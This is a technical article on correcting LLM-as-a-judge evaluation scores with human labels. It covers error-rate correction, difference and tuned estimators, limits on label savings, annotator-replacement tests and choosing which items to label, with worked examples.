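Human labels on a random sample of a judge's verdicts can show how far the judge's overall score is off and in which direction. A developer can then correct the score, but still won't know which of the unlabelled verdicts are wrong.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's good answers and fails 70% of its bad ones. If 70 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 63 of those and 9 of the 30 bad ones, for a score of 72%. The correction runs this calculation in reverse. With P for the pass rate, G for the share of good answers that pass and B for the share of bad answers that fail,

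true accuracy = (P + B − 1) / (G + B − 1).

Here that is 0.42/0.60, or 70%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges. The paper's main example is also a judge with rates of 90% and 70%. The judge's raw scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it, so a 10-point gap between two models shrinks to 6 points.

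A developer has to estimate G and B from human labels, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in them. Suppose people grade 200 of the model's answers and mark 140 good and 60 bad. Even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other answers, the corrected accuracy has a 95% margin of error of 8.2 points. The 200 human labels alone give an accuracy of 70% with a margin of only 6.4 points, so in this case the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

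Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If G and B are equal, both must be above about 85% when the model being judged is right half the time, and higher at any other accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost always missed it.

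Newer judges often fail the condition too. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and graded model. The correction needed fewer human labels than plain human grading for six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. These figures already assume unlimited free verdicts and the best possible split of labels between good and bad answers, which a developer can't arrange before knowing which answers are good.

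Correction helped most when GPT-5.5 graded Llama 3.1 8B, where 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores gave an estimate as precise as 145 labels alone. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, the same method with 100 labels was only as precise as 25 labels alone, although 84% of Sonnet's verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 answers 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often as Sonnet.

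### Why error rates don't carry over

Suppose the same judge grades a model from its own family. It still passes 90% of the good answers, but it fails only 60% of the bad ones, because it would have made many of the same mistakes. If the pass rate is again 72%, the true accuracy is (0.72 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 64%. A developer who reused the first model's error rates would report 70%.

Reusing the rates is tempting because it saves labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as G and B stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when they don't. For a model with true accuracy A, borrowed rates give an error of

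[A × (difference in G) − (1 − A) × (difference in B)] / (G + B − 1).

Each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed rate, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates. For the sibling, this gives 0.36 × 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.06, the six points above.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro and measured error rates on a third of the questions. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge.

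| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Bad answers failed | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Score corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |

The raw scores ranked the models in the wrong order, and correcting both with Qwen's rates widened the false gap from 13 points to 33. Correcting each model with its own rates removed the false certainty, but the interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Qwen's corrected score was still 14 points too low even with its own rates, because the correction divides by only 0.38, which magnified small errors in the measured rates.

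The models differed mainly in how many of their good answers the judges passed, so shared mistakes are not the only reason error rates vary. Gemma 4 31B passed far fewer good answers from its relative Gemma 3 (74.6%) than from Qwen (97.5%). The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient. The reference label depended only on the letter, so a judge that rejected a correct answer for insufficient reasoning could be marked wrong.

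Small differences in the rates can matter too. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and Mistral Large's verdicts on them did not differ significantly in overall quality. The correction with shared rates still put Gemma 3 about 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Adding the gap between people and the judge

A simpler method skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly:

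estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled items.

In the first example, people mark 140 of the 200 labelled answers as good and the judge passes 144. The gap is −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 72% − 2 points, or 70%. Among 200 of the sibling's answers, people would mark 128 as good and the judge would again pass 144. The gap would then be −8 points and the estimate 64%. The developer has to label some of the sibling's own answers to find this larger gap.

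Chaganty and colleagues proposed essentially this method in 2018 for correcting automated scores in language processing, and Angelopoulos and colleagues named it prediction-powered inference in 2023. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator.

The difference estimator is better than human labels alone if its variance is lower. With n human labels, the variance of their average is A(1 − A)/n, which is 0.21/n for a model with accuracy A = 70%. If the judge has graded a very large number of answers, its mean score adds almost no uncertainty, so nearly all of the difference estimator's variance comes from the gap, which is the human label minus the judge's score. The gap is +1 when the judge fails a good answer (7% of answers), −1 when it passes a bad one (9%) and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.07 + 0.09 − 0.02²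 = 0.1596, so the difference estimator has a variance of about 0.1596/n, which is lower than 0.21/n.

The same judge would increase the variance for a model with 90% accuracy. It would wrongly fail 9% of all answers and wrongly pass 3%, giving a variance of 0.1164/n, compared with 0.09/n for the human labels alone. In general, the method helps when the judge's error rate, minus the square of the average gap between its scores and the human labels, is below A(1 − A), where A is the graded model's accuracy. This condition becomes harder to meet as the graded model improves.

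Giving the judge less weight avoids most of this loss. The tuned version starts from the human average and adds only a fraction λ of the judge's correction:

estimate = human mean on labelled items + λ × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on labelled items).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the plain difference estimator. With the best λ, the variance is A(1 − A)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in the example, the best λ is 0.625 and ρ² is 0.375. Here is how the methods compare with 200 human labels.

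| Method | 95% margin of error | Human labels alone for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 8.2 points | 120 |
| Human labels alone | 6.4 points | 200 |
| Difference estimator | 5.5 points | 263 |
| Tuned difference estimator | 5.0 points | 320 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two-way labels and large samples, the tuned difference estimator is the most precise of the three methods that use a judge, followed by the plain difference estimator and then the error-rate correction, unless the judge is perfect. The paper also tests the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons, using human labels for 10% of each set. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the error-rate correction, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain difference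 estimator and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned one. The human labels alone, about 45 per set, would give an interval roughly 0.25 wide, so using these judges did not make the estimates more precise. In half of the six combinations of judge and set, G and B added up to only 1.14, where guessing gives 1.

Tuning can also make the estimate worse, because the developer must estimate λ from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data, the tuned version beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. They also found that using the same labels for both λ and the estimate tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other fixes this, but raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 labels.

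The labelled items must also be a random sample of the items being scored. Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from an easier test on which 90% were good. The judge would pass 84% of those, the gap would be +6 points, and the plain difference estimator would give 78% instead of 70%. The error-rate correction would still give 70% if G and B were the same on both tests.

In Fiedler's biology test, the tuned version correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Its estimate in mathematics was close to the true value. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score describes a whole query.

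### Why the saving has a limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can cut the human labels needed by more than half. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Each answer is good or bad, and the judge gives one of the same two verdicts.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
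- The method is right on average whatever the judge's error rates, and uses only labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

The proof first shows that no such method has a lower variance than the tuned difference estimator. A judge can therefore make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. The proof then shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the fourth assumption.

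For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge's verdicts are also 90% right. The most helpful judge with that accuracy fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. Every answer that passes is then good, and all the uncertainty is in the 20 that fail, half of which are good. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each human label is equivalent to 1.8 labels without the judge. When the judge is as accurate as the model, the bound is twice the model's accuracy, which approaches 2 only as accuracy approaches 100%.

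Dorner and colleagues then used real answers to measure the largest possible reduction in the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, they graded other models using the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the key. The reduction was less than 50% in every case except when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was less than 50% for all six models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was less than 50% even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

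Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when it graded Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate, but not when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

Even a fairly accurate judge can need correcting. Dorner and colleagues scored models on MMLU against Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, and the ranking of the ten best models changed a great deal. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made random errors kept almost the same ranking. Random errors lower every model's score in a similar way, but errors that the judge shares with some models favour those models.

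### A small judge grading a larger model

A small judge can fall far short of the limit of two. In the moderation example, if each model grades the other by checking whether their labels match, both score 86%, but the two judges differ greatly in how much they add to the human labels.

| Judge | Model graded | Good labels passed | Bad labels failed | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
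| Large | Small | 97.5% | 60% | 357 |
| Small | Large | 86.7% | 20% | 201 |

The small model is nearly useless as a judge because it shares 80 of the large model's 100 mistakes. The large model is right on 91% of the posts where the two models' labels match and 86% of those where they differ, so knowing whether they match barely changes the accuracy to expect. If the two models' errors were independent, 200 human labels combined with the small model's verdicts would be about as useful as 240 human labels alone.

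Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for a two-label task where the larger model correctly labels every item the small judge does, plus some others. The judge then marks all of the larger model's mistakes as correct, and using it can save at most a ninth of the human labels. It also ranks such models in reverse order of accuracy, because more accurate models disagree with the judge more often.

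The factor-of-two limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model, not on its size. A small judge that has reference answers, or that only has to check a calculation, may be right far more often than the large model it grades, in which case the limit doesn't apply. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, each human label can be worth up to four labels without the judge, and with a tenth as many errors, up to 20. A developer can check which case applies by labelling a few dozen answers and comparing the judge's error rate with the model's.

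### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Some researchers want to use a model's labels in place of a human annotator's, rather than correct them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the others on each item. Ties count in favour of both.

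Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better on 15, the person on 12, and they tie on 73. The model is then at least as good on 88% of items and the person on 85%. A three-point lead could easily be chance, but the test gives the model an allowance because it costs less. If the allowance is 10 points, the results only have to show that the model is less than 10 points behind, which they do here. After a correction for testing several annotators, the model passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of them.

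Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open ones, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and passed on eight of the datasets. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped on most datasets, but asking for reasoning or combining several models did not bring similar gains.

A model that passes the test may still need correcting, because the test compares agreement item by item and doesn't measure whether the differences cancel out. In the example, the 12 items on which the person did better could all be harmless posts that the model flagged. The model would then overstate how much harmful content a site has.

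The test also has a weakness when raters have good reasons to differ. It compares the model with each remaining person instead of a single majority label, so a minority opinion counts, but the majority can still outweigh it. Suppose two of ten raters recognise a slur that the other eight don't. A model that sides with the eight ties with each of them and beats the two, so it passes even though its labels leave out the only informed view.

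The error-rate correction has no good way to handle items that raters disagree on, because it needs each answer to be good or bad. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule. The difference estimator can instead use the share of raters who find a post harmful, say 0.2, as the human label, and it then estimates the average share across all posts. The result still depends on who the raters are. The comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed that two panels can value different things, and a correction based on one panel estimates only that panel's opinion.

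### Choosing which items to label

Reviewing only the posts on which the models disagree helps find mistakes, but it gives a biased estimate of how common they are. In the moderation example, the large model is right on 86% of the disputed posts and 90% of all posts. To get an unbiased estimate, a developer can draw random samples from both the disputed and the agreed posts, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all posts.

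Choi and colleagues applied this method to groups based on the graded model's stated confidence. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it is only used to sort answers into groups. In 5,000 simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, with 200 labels each, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. Random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points, and would need roughly 50 more labels to reach 2.5. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence group and that group received too few labels.

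The ideal number of labels for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by the spread of good and bad answers in it. For most judges, dividing labels this way brings only a small gain. With the 90%/70% judge from the first example, the best split between passed and failed answers raises the value of a label from 1.60 to 1.63. But with the ideal judge with 90% accuracy, which never passes a bad answer, a developer could put every label on the 20% of answers that fail, raising the value of a label to 9. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it assumes random labelling. However, the developer would need to know that the judge never passes a bad answer, and can't check this without labelling some passed answers.

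Dorner and colleagues tested a more ordinary grouping, the 57 subjects of MMLU. The value of a label was still below two in every subject when GPT-4 graded stronger models, but the value exceeded two in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4.

Other methods choose which items people label in order to measure the judge itself. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. It draws 20 random subsets of items and calculates how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label only the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all items. Across 15 datasets, including summaries, stories and medical texts, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy.

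The method's typical error is smaller, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be right on average. It works only if a subset that represents agreement among models also represents agreement between the judge and people. That is less likely on tasks where models share a bias that people don't have, such as the tutoring conversations in which three models all diagnosed too many conceptual gaps.
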